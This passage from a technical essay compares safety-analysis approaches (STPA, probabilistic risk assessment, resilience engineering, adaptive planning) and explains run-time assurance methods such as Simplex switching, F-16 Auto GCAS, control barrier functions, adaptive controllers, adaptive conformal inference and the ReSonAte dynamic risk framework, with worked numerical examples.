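One of their examples is a helicopter that has lost its generators and is running on batteries. The unsafe control action is that the crew do not switch off enough equipment for the batteries to last until a safe landing. The analyst then asks why a competent crew might fail to do this. Other warnings may hide the one about the generators, so the crew do not know they are on battery power. They may know it but have no display of how long the batteries will last. Or they may know both and still be unsure what to switch off, because the manuals contained an instruction to disconnect unnecessary equipment but no list of the items that used the most power.

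Each explanation leads to a design requirement, such as a display of remaining battery time or an automatic power-saving mode. The analyst can write these requirements without estimating how often a crew will face this situation.

### The Black Hawk and the naval vessel

Abrecht and colleagues examined only the warnings for the electrical and flight control systems and found 126 unsafe control actions. Their results covered all the hazards that the official safety assessment listed for those two systems, as well as many causes missing from it.

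The official analysts rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. Leveson writes in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that they considered only two protections, backup hardware and rigorous software development. Backup hardware does not protect against a design mistake that both computers share. Rigorous programming does not help if the requirements are wrong, and Leveson attributes almost all software-related accidents to flawed requirements. She reports that STPA found realistic ways for each of the supposedly improbable failures to happen.

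The official analysts also rated failures one at a time. They rated the loss of the altitude, heading or airspeed display in poor visibility as marginal, although a crew that lost several of these at once could easily fly into the ground. They gave loss of communication the same rating. In 1994, American fighters shot down two Black Hawks over northern Iraq after communication broke down between the helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar aircraft. The accident shows that the rating was too low, but it is not evidence that STPA can predict accidents, since anyone analysing Black Hawks in 2016 could have known about it.

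Some of this criticism applies to the risk matrix but not to PRA. A risk matrix is a grid on which analysts assign each hazard a severity category and a likelihood category. Analysts who fill in the grid one failure at a time will miss combinations of failures, but PRA uses fault trees, whose cut sets are such combinations. The criticism that also applies to PRA concerns design errors, software, and crews who act sensibly on bad information. Apostolakis had conceded most of these points in 2003.

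The comparison is also not independent, because Leveson co-wrote the helicopter study and most of her co-authors worked with her at MIT. Abrecht and colleagues admit that they could not compare all the results one to one, because the two analyses had different aims. They also could not measure how many of the additional causes would ever have led to an accident. Blind trials would be more convincing. Leveson and Thomas write that in some comparisons the analysts did not know that an accident had already happened, and that only STPA found its cause, but for details they refer readers to workshop presentations.

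Leveson's other case is a naval support vessel whose computer system automatically keeps it in position beside another vessel. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis Applied to an Offshore Supply Vessel Dynamic Positioning* (Abrecht, 2016), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, compares STPA with an independent team's fault tree for such vessels. In the fault tree for automatic operation, a collision requires a hardware or software failure, a turn towards the other vessel (probability 0.5) and an operator who fails to prevent the collision (probability 0.015).

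Abrecht objects that the last figure depends on the circumstances. The crew are supposed to reset the alarm thresholds as the vessels get closer. If they are busy and forget, the alarm will come late and they will be much more likely to fail, even though no equipment has broken. The risk analyst could add a branch for forgotten thresholds, but only after someone noticed the problem.

Tests can miss such problems too. In trials of the vessel, engineers disabled each of its three signal processing units in turn. It held its position every time, but it was almost stationary during the trials. Each unit controls its own set of thrusters, engines and rudders, so Abrecht warns that losing one during a manoeuvre could contribute to a collision.

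Leveson writes that the vessel went into operation on the basis of the official risk assessment, that the STPA analysis was ignored, and that the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. She does not name the vessels, but the accident may be the one described in the U.S. Navy's notice *USS Louisiana Collision at Sea* (2016). In that accident, a ballistic-missile submarine and a support vessel collided off Washington State on 18 August 2016, three months after Abrecht finished his thesis. The Navy was still investigating when it published the notice.

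Leveson claims only that the accident "sounds like" a scenario that STPA had identified. Abrecht had listed 46 unsafe control actions and 171 recommended requirements, and so long a list was fairly likely to include something resembling the accident. The case suggests that the Navy should have read the analysis, but it is weak evidence that STPA predicts accidents better than a fault tree.

### Strength of controls instead of likelihood

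Managers who receive 171 recommendations have to decide which to deal with first. In a PRA, the probabilities help them to do so. Leveson proposes replacing likelihood with the strength of the potential controls, and suggests four ranks:

1. Designers can eliminate the cause.
2. Designers can make the cause less common or keep it under control.
3. The system or its operators can detect the cause and limit its effects.
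4. Only training and procedures are available.

This ranking's main attraction is that engineers can use it early, when they still have a choice of designs but no failure data. Leveson used a more elaborate version for NASA, whose engineers had generated hundreds of possible designs for crewed space missions. Experts rated the cost and difficulty of each safety measure as low, medium or high, and its effectiveness from 1 to 4. A program then used weighted averages to combine these ratings with the severity of the hazards into a single score for each design.

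One of Leveson's complaints about the risk matrix is that its categories are ordinal. They give an order but not a distance, so nobody can do sophisticated calculations with them. Her own weighted averages have the same weakness. The four ranks also leave out how often a cause arises. If training is the only control against two causes, they get the same rank even if one comes up on every flight and the other once in the life of the fleet, although any manager would deal with the frequent one first.

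Leveson acknowledges that her proposal assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely. She thinks this is better than assuming old failure rates will apply to new designs, or making up probabilities for software and people. Her defence is good for a spacecraft that nobody has built, but less persuasive for pumps and valves with decades of records. She accepts that engineers can calculate how much redundancy reduces critical hardware failures.

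Her method also applies once the system is running. Designers' assumptions about how and where people will use a system become less accurate over time. Diogo Castilho, one of her doctoral students, developed a version called Active STPA to detect early signs of changes that increase risk.

### Resilience engineering

Apostolakis admitted that risk assessments leave out crews' ability to improvise and rescue a situation. Resilience engineers mainly study this ability. Their field began at a symposium in Sweden in 2004. *Toward General Principles for Resilience Engineering* (Yu, Schoon and colleagues, 2020) traces its ideas partly to the ecologist C. S. Holling, who studied how ecosystems persist or reorganise after a disturbance.

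Hollnagel and his colleagues say a resilient organisation needs four abilities. It must monitor its own condition and surroundings, respond to disruptions with prepared actions and some spare capacity, learn from experience, and anticipate trouble. They define resilience as a system's ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance so that it can keep working in expected and unexpected conditions.

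Yu and colleagues argue against relying on a prior estimate because protection changes behaviour. They cite evidence that once a levee is built, people build more on the land behind it and gradually forget about floods. Suppose engineers design a levee to withstand any flood up to the size that comes once in 200 years. They may have estimated the probability of a flood correctly, but the damage a larger one would do grows every year, partly because the levee works so well. The community also gets less practice in coping with floods. An analyst could update the exposure figures every few years, but the loss of practice is harder to quantify.

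Park, Seager and colleagues (2013), in *Integrating Risk and Resilience Approaches to Catastrophe Management in Engineering Systems*, object to defining resilience as the probability that a system will pass a point of no return, because they argue that this turns resilience back into risk. They regard resilience as something a system does by repeatedly sensing, anticipating, learning and adapting, so nobody can measure it by examining the parts alone.

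Their example is the response to the 2011 Mississippi floods. In May that year, US Army engineers blew up part of a levee at Birds Point, Missouri, and flooded about 130,000 acres of farmland to lower the river near the town of Cairo, Illinois. They were watching the river and responding to it, as the resilience school recommends. But much of their capacity to adapt came from a plan made decades earlier. They could flood the farmland only because Congress had authorised its use as a floodway in 1928, after the great flood of the previous year.

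Park and colleagues call risk analysis and resilience complementary, as do Yu and colleagues, and the risk analyst Terje Aven argues that resilience management still needs judgements about risk. The resilience approach offers weaker evidence for a regulator to use before a system enters service. A company can show that it has a monitoring team and holds exercises, but nobody knows how well it will handle a surprise until one comes. Yu and colleagues also say that the field lacks an integrated account of the conditions that produce abilities such as learning.

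Autonomous systems pose another difficulty, because Yu and colleagues place most of the ability to adapt in people. They reason that pipes and power lines cannot adapt by themselves, though they allow that some computer-controlled equipment can learn. A driverless car has no crew to improvise, and the company's engineers can learn from an incident only after it has happened.

### Leveson against Hollnagel

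Leveson edited one of the founding books of resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006. In 2020 she criticized Hollnagel's account of her field, safety engineering. He had distinguished Safety-I, the effort to stop things going wrong, from Safety-II, the study of why things usually go right and how people adjust their work to make that happen.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls Hollnagel's Safety-I a straw man. Hollnagel wrote that the usual practice of accident analysis and risk assessment implies that designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. Leveson replies that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns". She adds that if they thought they had foreseen and prevented everything, they would calculate a risk of zero and have no reason to assess it. She also accuses Hollnagel of confusing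 workplace safety with the safety of engineered systems, and of giving almost no examples or references.

Leveson is probably right about what engineers believe, but an organisation can act as though its list of possible accidents were complete even if none of its engineers thinks so. Hollnagel's description does have some basis in what institutions have written. In its 1956 letter, for example, the Atomic Energy Commission demanded that someone recognise all possible accidents. Leveson herself criticises the Black Hawk's analysts for assuming that crews would respond correctly to failures.

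Leveson's more important disagreement with Safety-II is about where resilience comes from. She also wants systems to be flexible and adaptable, but she says engineers must design the whole system to be so, and she thinks Safety-II relies almost entirely on the operators. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward", towards industries that have many accidents and blame them on operators. For example, if a display hides an important warning and the pilot copes anyway, she would redesign the display before praising the pilot.

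Leveson says Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking existing practices and then recommends keeping them alongside Safety-II. So the two disagree less about what an organisation should do than about where it should spend additional money. For a driverless car, Leveson has the better case, because there is no skilled operator on board to study. Hollnagel's approach makes more sense for the remote staff and fleet managers, who deal with unusual situations every day and usually handle them well.

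### Deciding in advance when to change course

Holling also influenced the planners. In the 1970s he and his colleagues developed adaptive management, in which managers of a fishery or forest treat each policy as an experiment. A fishery manager, for example, sets a catch limit, monitors the fish population, and revises the limit in response.

A flood barrier is harder to revise because it takes decades to plan and build. In 2013 the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues described a method for such cases, based on adaptation pathways. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, and map which measures could follow it. They then choose early steps that keep later options open. They also choose signposts (the measurements to watch) and triggers (the values at which someone must act).

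England's Environment Agency took a similar approach in its 2012 Thames Estuary 2100 plan for managing tidal flooding in London and along the estuary. The planners based it on a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 but made sure they could adapt it to as much as 2.7 metres. They did not have to agree on the probability of each level. For the first few decades, the plan consists mostly of maintaining and improving the existing walls and the Thames Barrier. Larger decisions, such as whether to upgrade the Barrier or build a new one downstream, come later.

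Meanwhile the agency monitors ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Barrier closes. The Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, which is about the most its engineers want in a year, because they also need time for maintenance. The agency fully reviews the plan about every ten years. The 2023 update, published after the first full review, brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency now intends to choose the long-term option by 2040 and have it in place by 2070.

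Those 30 years between decision and completion determine where the trigger has to be. If the existing defences stop being adequate at a sea level S, the sea is rising at a rate r, and the replacement takes L years, then the planners must act when the level reaches

S − rL.

If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the planners must start building when it is 15 centimetres below the limit, or 45 centimetres below if it rises 15 millimetres a year. They therefore need a reasonable forecast of how fast the sea will rise while they build, but they don't need to know how high it will be in 2100. They also use probabilities for ordinary weather, since the defences for most of London are meant to withstand a tidal flood with a 1 in 1,000 chance in any year.

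The method suits the Thames because the quantities to measure are well known and change slowly. It would have been less useful for the Mars Polar Lander, because nobody had thought to watch for false landing signals.

### The argument they share

The three schools can support a common argument, which uses a result from W. Ross Ashby, the cyberneticist whose theorem Gansch and Adee cite. Leveson and Thomas recommend his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which contains his law of requisite variety. Suppose a system can meet D different disturbances and its controller has R different responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then result from at most R disturbances, one for each response, so

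number of outcomes ≥ D ÷ R.

With 12 disturbances and three responses, the controller cannot reduce the number of outcomes below four. If only one outcome is acceptable, it needs 12 responses. The strongest version of the common argument then runs as follows:

1. A complex system will meet disturbances that nobody listed beforehand, or whose probabilities the experts cannot agree on.
2. A risk estimate made beforehand leaves out the unlisted disturbances and depends on disputed figures for the others, so it cannot show by itself that the system is safe.
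3. By the law of requisite variety, controllers can keep the system within safe limits only if they have enough different responses.
4. Signs of trouble will appear during operation, early enough for a response to work.
5. People or machines can develop new responses when the existing ones are not enough.
6. The safety case should therefore rest mainly on the ability to detect trouble and correct it.

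Apostolakis could accept the first two premises, since he never wanted the estimate to decide the matter alone. The conclusion depends much more on the other three premises.

Leveson relies most on premise 3, about having enough responses, because she wants engineers to design in the necessary controls. She needs only a weak form of premise 1, since she thinks STPA can find many of the unlisted disturbances before operation. But Ashby's law does not always require many controls. If stopping is safe after almost any disturbance, that one response can bring many different disturbances to the same acceptable outcome. This may be true of a car on a quiet street, but not of one in a freeway lane.

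The resilience school's case depends on premise 5, that people can invent new responses, because the school expects surprises for which nobody has prepared. Adaptive planners rely on that premise much less, since they choose their options in advance. Disagreement about the probabilities of listed disturbances is enough uncertainty for their case, even if there are no unlisted ones. But they do need premise 4, that the warning comes in time. On the Thames, they have allowed 30 years between choosing a response and completing it, whereas a driverless car approaching a line of cones at freeway speed has a few seconds.

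## How monitors, safety switches and adaptive controllers work

A driverless car a few seconds from a line of cones cannot wait for an engineer, so its designers have to build in the response beforehand. Control engineers and statisticians have several methods for doing this, most of which come with a mathematical proof. Every proof depends on assumptions that someone has to justify before the system operates.

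### Switching to a simpler controller

A neural network may drive well although nobody can prove what it will do in every situation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, notes that methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers. The Simplex architecture lets engineers use an unverified controller by adding a simple, verified backup controller and a run-time monitor that chooses which of the two is in charge.

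The rule for switching to the backup depends on which states are recoverable. A state is recoverable if the backup could take over there and keep the system safe from then on. For example, a car travelling at 72 km/h on a dry road is in a recoverable state 100 metres from an obstacle but not 10 metres from it. Before each step, the monitor calculates where the complex controller's next command would take the system. If that state is recoverable, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, while the system is still in a recoverable state. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable states, however bad the complex controller's commands are.

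The proof requires no knowledge of the complex controller, so the guarantee holds even if the controller's software contains undiscovered failure modes. This is probably the best answer advocates of monitoring have to the problem of incomplete lists. But the sensors, the backup, the definition of a safe state and the monitor's prediction of how the system moves must all be right, and an undiscovered failure mode in any of them can invalidate the guarantee.

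Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, express the requirement for a car's automatic emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of known safe states. This means that emergency braking from any state in S must lead to a state in S. They note that this assumes engineers can identify S, which is difficult on public roads because conditions change and nobody can specify every situation. For example, a monitor that checked only for collisions could have let Waymo's cars drive into the closure on US 101 if they hit nothing.

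Engineers can work out the recoverable states before operation and store them, or the monitor can simulate the backup's response from the current state each time it checks. The tutorial classes the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) as a design that simulates. Its complex controller is usually a human pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn or become disoriented. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

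The system waits until the last moment because an earlier recovery would interfere with pilots flying low on purpose. It must act earlier in a steeper dive. At a constant 200 metres a second, a 5 g pull-up uses about 130 metres of height from a 30-degree dive and about 480 metres from a 60-degree dive. Rolling the wings level uses more height. The system relies on GPS and a terrain database, according to AFRL, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, so an error in the aircraft's position or the map reduces the remaining margin.

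Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli division gave these figures as minimums when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The US Navy will also begin installing the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

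The saves are good evidence that the mechanism works, because the fate of an unconscious pilot in a dive is fairly clear. In one case a student in the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system levelled the wings and began to pull up, and the student came round in time to pull harder. But a count of saves leaves out the occasions when the system failed to act or acted needlessly. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, so if that is right, the system would prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The saves alone cannot confirm this estimate of how well the monitor will perform.

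Engineers cannot always verify the backup beforehand either. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that checks during operation can replace that verification. At each step the backup proposes a sequence of commands, starting from the state that the complex controller's next command would produce. The monitor lets the complex controller act only if this sequence is safe. If the check fails, the system carries out the last sequence that passed. The backup can therefore be a neural network that occasionally gives unsafe commands. In one case study, neural networks of this kind provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s. The monitor's model of the aircraft still has to be accurate, because every check depends on it.

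A vehicle can also avoid every collision and still fail to complete its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing switches and filters mainly prevent collisions, keep the vehicle within the drivable area and make sure the next manoeuvre is possible. Its framework checks whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget. A robotaxi that stops whenever its monitor raises an alarm might pass a collision check but end up stuck in a freeway lane.

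### Barrier functions

A Simplex monitor replaces the complex controller's command completely. Another kind of filter, which engineers often build with a control barrier function, changes the command only as much as safety requires.

The designer chooses a function h of the system's state x so that h(x) ≥ 0 when the system is safe and h(x) < 0 when it is not. For a drone near a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus one metre. The controller then has to satisfy

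dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes. When the margin is large it may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate falls as the margin does, and at h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all.

To see why this keeps the system safe, multiply h by exp(αt). The product changes at the rate exp(αt) × (dh/dt + αh), which the condition prevents from being negative. The product therefore never falls below its starting value h(0), and so

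h(t) ≥ h(0) × exp(−αt).

The right side of the condition never becomes negative if the system starts out safe. Many times a second, the filter computes the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the main controller's command. If the main controller's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

A car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle covers 10 metres if it takes half a second to start braking. If it then brakes at b metres per second squared (m/s²), it needs another v²/(2b) metres to stop, where v is its speed. At 6 m/s², which a dry road allows, the braking distance is 33 metres and the total is 43. On an icy road that allows only 2 m/s², the braking distance is 100 metres and the total is 110.

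A natural barrier function is the distance d to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

h = d − (τv + v²/(2b)),

where τ is the delay. If the car brakes at a rate u, then dh/dt = −v + u(τ + v/b), so the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ (v − αh) ÷ (τ + v/b).

With b at 6 m/s² and α at 1 per second, the filter does nothing when the obstacle is 80 metres away. If the car is still doing 20 metres a second at 60 metres, the filter demands gentle braking of 0.9 m/s². At 50 metres it demands 3.5, and at 43 metres, where h reaches zero, 5.2. A smaller α makes the car start braking earlier and more gently. (The formula treats the delay only as extra distance. A full design would also include it in the model of the brakes.)

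A disturbance, such as a slope or a gust of wind, can make the margin shrink faster than the model predicts. If it can reduce dh/dt by at most D, the designer makes the filter demand

dh/dt ≥ −αh + D

from the undisturbed model. Then the real margin still satisfies the original condition. In the braking example, a 5 per cent downhill slope takes about 0.5 m/s² off the braking, so the filter has to ask for that much more. At the 43-metre limit this raises the demand from 5.2 to 5.7 m/s², which the brakes can still deliver.

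If the disturbance exceeds the bound by E, the argument guarantees only that h stays above −E/α. The car may enter the unsafe region, but only by a limited amount, as long as the brakes can deliver the braking the filter commands. On ice they can't, because the ice reduces braking by 4 m/s². The filter would have to command 9.2 m/s², and the brakes can deliver at most 6 m/s² even on a dry road.

The table shows what happens if a car designed for braking at 6 m/s² waits until the obstacle is 43 metres away and then brakes as hard as the road allows.

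| Braking the road allows | Distance needed to stop | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 43 m | 0 |
| 4 m/s² | 60 m | 12 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 110 m | 16 m/s |

On ice the car hits the obstacle at 59 km/h, even though its software worked as designed. The designer could assume ice all the time, but then the car would have to keep 110 metres clear ahead on a dry summer road, and other drivers would fill the gap. Somebody has to choose the bound beforehand, and this requires a judgement about roads similar to the judgements made in a risk assessment. Choosing the bound is a form of uncertainty quantification, though it needs no probability.

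A function h is a valid control barrier function only if the controls can satisfy the condition at every safe state. In *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States*, AL-Sunni, Almubarak and Dolan (2025) list finding a valid function as an open problem, along with handling the limits of motors and brakes and choosing settings that balance safety against performance.

### Controllers that adjust themselves

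An adaptive controller deals with an unknown quantity by adjusting to it during operation. A common design, the model-reference controller, compares the system with a model of the behavior the designer wants and corrects its own settings when the two differ.

Suppose a drone moves along a straight line with velocity x. Its motors provide an acceleration u, and air drag slows it in proportion to its velocity:

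dx/dt = u − θx.

The drag coefficient θ is constant but unknown. The designer wants the drone to approach a commanded velocity r smoothly, as an imaginary drone with velocity y does when dy/dt = k(r − y), where k is a positive constant. The controller uses an estimate q of the drag coefficient to cancel the drag:

u = k(r − x) + qx.

If q equals θ, the drag cancels exactly and the real drone behaves like the imaginary one. If not, the velocities differ by a tracking error e = x − y, which changes at the rate

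de/dt = −ke + (q − θ)x.

The update law for the estimate is

dq/dt = −γex,

where γ is a positive constant that sets the speed of adaptation. If the drone is flying forwards faster than the model, the controller is cancelling too much drag, and the law lowers q.

The proof that this works uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy and can never increase. Here it is

V = e²/2 + (q − θ)²/(2γ).

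Differentiating V gives e × de/dt + (q − θ)/γ × dq/dt. When you substitute the two equations above, the terms containing the unknown (q − θ) cancel, and what remains is

dV/dt = −ke².

So V falls whenever the tracking error e is nonzero. V cannot fall below zero, so the total of ke² over all time is at most the starting value of V. If the command r is bounded, the error's rate of change is bounded too, so the error cannot keep returning in ever briefer spikes. The tracking error must therefore tend to zero.

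This argument does not guarantee that q approaches θ. Suppose a gust has left the drone drifting at 1 metre a second and the command is to hover, so r and y are both zero. Let k and γ be 1 and the true drag coefficient 0.5, and start the estimate at 0. The drift dies away as expected, but the estimate moves from 0 to about −0.3, further from the true value. A negative drag coefficient would mean that air makes the drone go faster. V has still fallen, because the tracking error fell by more than the error in the estimate grew.

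A hovering drone experiences no drag, so its motion contains no information about drag and the estimate stops changing. If the drone flew steadily at 5 metres a second, the error could reach zero only if (q − θ) × 5 did too, so the estimate would become correct. With a second unknown, such as a constant push from the wind, steady flight would reveal only the combined force at that speed. The errors in the two estimates could cancel at 5 metres a second but not at 15. To learn all the unknowns, the controller needs sufficiently varied motion, which engineers call persistent excitation.

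The guarantee is therefore about long-run behaviour. In the meantime, the tracking error can be as large as the square root of 2V(0), where V(0) is the starting value of V. If the drone starts with no tracking error and its estimate is 0.5 too low, this limit is 0.5 metres a second when γ is 1. A larger γ lowers the limit, but very fast adaptation can itself cause instability. The proof also assumes that drag is proportional to velocity, θ stays constant and the drone measures its velocity exactly.

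A drone close to a wall may crash while its tracking error is still shrinking toward zero. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025), in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, deal with this by combining adaptation with a barrier function. Their controller keeps the distance between the model's path and the boundary of the safe region larger than the current tracking error. If the real system lags a metre behind the model, the model has to stay more than a metre inside the boundary. As the error vanishes, this buffer shrinks to a small value the designer chooses.

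This is better than a fixed margin, which would have to allow for the worst possible parameter for as long as the system ran. The buffer depends on the tracking error, which vanishes even if the estimate never becomes correct. Fisher and colleagues still need a known range that contains the unknown parameter. Their first design also needs a safe region that is large compared with the possible tracking error, which grows with the initial error in the estimate, so a drone in a narrow corridor might need a fairly accurate estimate before take-off. Their second design doesn't need such a large safe region and also handles motors of unknown strength. They proved both designs safe for systems with constant parameters and tested them in simulation.

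AL-Sunni and colleagues build the safety limit into the system the controller must stabilise. They add a variable based on a quantity such as 1/h, which grows without limit as h approaches zero. A controller that keeps this variable finite therefore keeps the system safe. Their method uses one update law for both safety and performance, whereas earlier adaptive barrier methods needed two. They tested it in simulations of an inverted pendulum, a car's cruise control and a drone with unknown drag.

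Their method does not need a known range for the unknown parameter, but it makes the demanding assumption that the designer can find a suitable Lyapunov function for the enlarged system. If an unknown force can be stronger than the motors or brakes, no such function exists, because no controller could keep the system safe.

### Prediction regions that correct themselves

Adaptive conformal inference, which the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts how cautious a system's predictions are. Suppose a car's software predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, draws a circle around that point, and keeps the car out of the circle.

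Ordinary conformal prediction sets the circle's radius from past prediction errors. If the designer accepts a miss rate of 10 per cent, the radius is the distance that 90 per cent of those errors fell within. As long as new pedestrians behave like the earlier ones, about 10 per cent will end up outside their circles, regardless of which software made the predictions. But pedestrians outside a school at closing time may behave differently, and the circles may be too small.

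The adaptive version corrects the radius after each prediction. Let err(t) be 1 if the pedestrian ended up outside the circle at step t, and 0 otherwise. The update is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

In this formula α is the target miss rate and is unrelated to the α in the barrier condition. The working rate α(t) determines the next circle, whose radius covers a share 1 − α(t) of past errors, and γ sets the size of the correction. With a target of 0.1 and γ at 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which enlarges the next circle, while each success raises it by 0.001, which shrinks the circle, so nine successes cancel one miss.

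The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T predictions,

α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × (αT − number of misses).

The working rate cannot drift far. If it falls below zero, the circle covers everything, so the next prediction cannot miss and the rate rises again. If it goes above one, the circle shrinks to nothing, the next prediction misses and the rate falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives

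|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) ÷ (γT).

If the working rate starts at the target of 0.1, the right side is 91/T. The miss rate is then guaranteed to be between 0.9 and 19.1 per cent after 1,000 predictions, and between 9.1 and 10.9 per cent after 10,000. These limits hold even if the pedestrians are trying to fool the car, because the proof does not depend on how they move.

The bound is impressive for forecasting when mistakes are tolerable, but it offers much less to a pedestrian. It treats all misses alike, whether the pedestrian stepped back onto the pavement or in front of the car, and it allows a miss on the first prediction. A car that kills someone because of a miss on its third prediction can still satisfy the bound after 10,000 predictions if it keeps driving. But the authorities would probably take it off the road, so it would never make the later successful predictions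 that bring the average miss rate back to 10 per cent.

Misses can also come in a row, and in the example 12 are possible before the circle covers everything. Every success shrinks the next circle, so a good record makes the car less cautious until misses return. If the designer set a much lower target, such as one miss in a billion, but kept γ at 0.01, the uncertainty in the bound would become as small as the target only after about 100 billion predictions. One car making ten predictions a second would take roughly 300 years to make that many.

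The update also requires data on whether each prediction was right. The car can usually detect where a pedestrian went a second later, but it may never determine whether the object it avoided was a rock or a plastic bag. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, identifies this lack of ground truth during operation as the limitation of run-time monitoring in general.

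### A risk estimate that changes on the road

A risk assessment made before an autonomous car operates has to average over rain and sunshine because nobody knows which the car will meet. Once the car is on the road, it can detect the actual weather. For this reason, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) propose in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that part of the safety assessment take place during operation. The system would keep assessing the risk around it and its current ability to brake, steer and sense its surroundings, so it could avoid always assuming the worst.

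ReSonAte, a framework from Vanderbilt University, does this numerically. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, which engineers draw at the design stage (Hartsell, Ramakrishna et al., 2021). The diagram shows threats on the left, the "top event" (the moment when control of the hazard is lost) in the middle, and the harm that can follow on the right. Safeguards are marked on the lines between them.

In their example, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path. The top event is the car approaching one of them at an unsafe speed, and the harm is a collision. The neural network that drives the car is the safeguard before the top event, because it should slow the car in time. Automatic emergency braking, which uses radar, is the safeguard after the top event.

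A bow-tie diagram normally stays the same once someone has drawn it. ReSonAte makes the frequency of each threat and the success rate of each safeguard depend on the current state s, which includes faults in the system, the weather and the readings of the car's monitors. For the example, the collision rate is

R(s) = [f₁(s)(1 − p₁(s)) + f₂(s)(1 − p₂(s))] × (1 − p₃(s)),

where f₁ and f₂ are the number of pedestrians and vehicles the car meets per minute, p₁ and p₂ are the network's chances of handling each, and p₃ is the chance that emergency braking works. The table uses invented figures to show how the estimate changes.

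| | Clear day | Heavy rain and a blurred camera |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians and vehicles met per minute | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that the network fails to slow in time | 5% | 40% |
| Chance that emergency braking fails | 10% | 30% |
| Estimated collisions per minute | 0.0075 | 0.18 |

The number of threats is the same, but the estimated risk is 24 times higher. If the estimate passes a threshold, the car can switch to a fallback, such as stopping.

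The success rates come from simulation. To find out how well the network copes with other vehicles, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 scenes in which a vehicle in the car's path was the only threat. If there were n scenes with a particular condition, such as a blurred left camera, and the car approached too fast in k of them, the estimated success rate was

p = 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which keeps a small sample from producing a probability of exactly zero or one. The network's success depended on seven such conditions. Six were whether each of the three cameras was blurred and whether it was blocked. The seventh was the output of another neural network, which used ordinary conformal prediction to detect images unlike those in its training data. The researchers estimated the effect of each condition separately and combined the estimates, assuming the conditions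 were independent.

The researchers tested ReSonAte's estimates in 608 simulated runs with varying weather, brightness and camera faults. The simulated car crashed often, averaging 0.829 collisions a minute. In one run, the researchers increased the brightness of the camera images after 27 seconds, and the car crashed 11 seconds later. Estimated and actual collision rates rose together, although ReSonAte tended to overestimate when it predicted more than one collision a minute.

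Hartsell and colleagues also compared the changing estimate with a fixed one. The fixed rate was the true average over all the runs, which no analyst could have known beforehand, so the comparison favoured the fixed rate. The changing estimate still fitted the results better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. The full set of results was about 26 trillion times more probable under the changing estimate, which is overwhelming evidence that it contained real information. However, the average improvement over the 608 runs was only about 5 per cent per run. The researchers measured how well the estimates matched the collisions, but did not report how many collisions the car would have avoided by stopping when the estimate rose.

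The calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a desktop computer with four graphics processors. A car moving at 20 metres a second travels nearly 4 metres in the added time. This adds to its stopping distance, so the monitoring reduces the margin it is meant to protect.

A second test simulated an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. When one of its six thrusters dropped to 60 per cent efficiency, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. Hartsell and colleagues were still checking these estimates against more runs when they published.

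ReSonAte multiplies the failure probabilities of its safeguards, which is only correct if they fail independently. A fault tree has the same weakness, but ReSonAte handles a common cause better if it is part of the state s. For example, heavy rain that weakens both the cameras and the radar lowers both success rates at once. ReSonAte still misses common causes outside the state, such as an unmonitored power fault.

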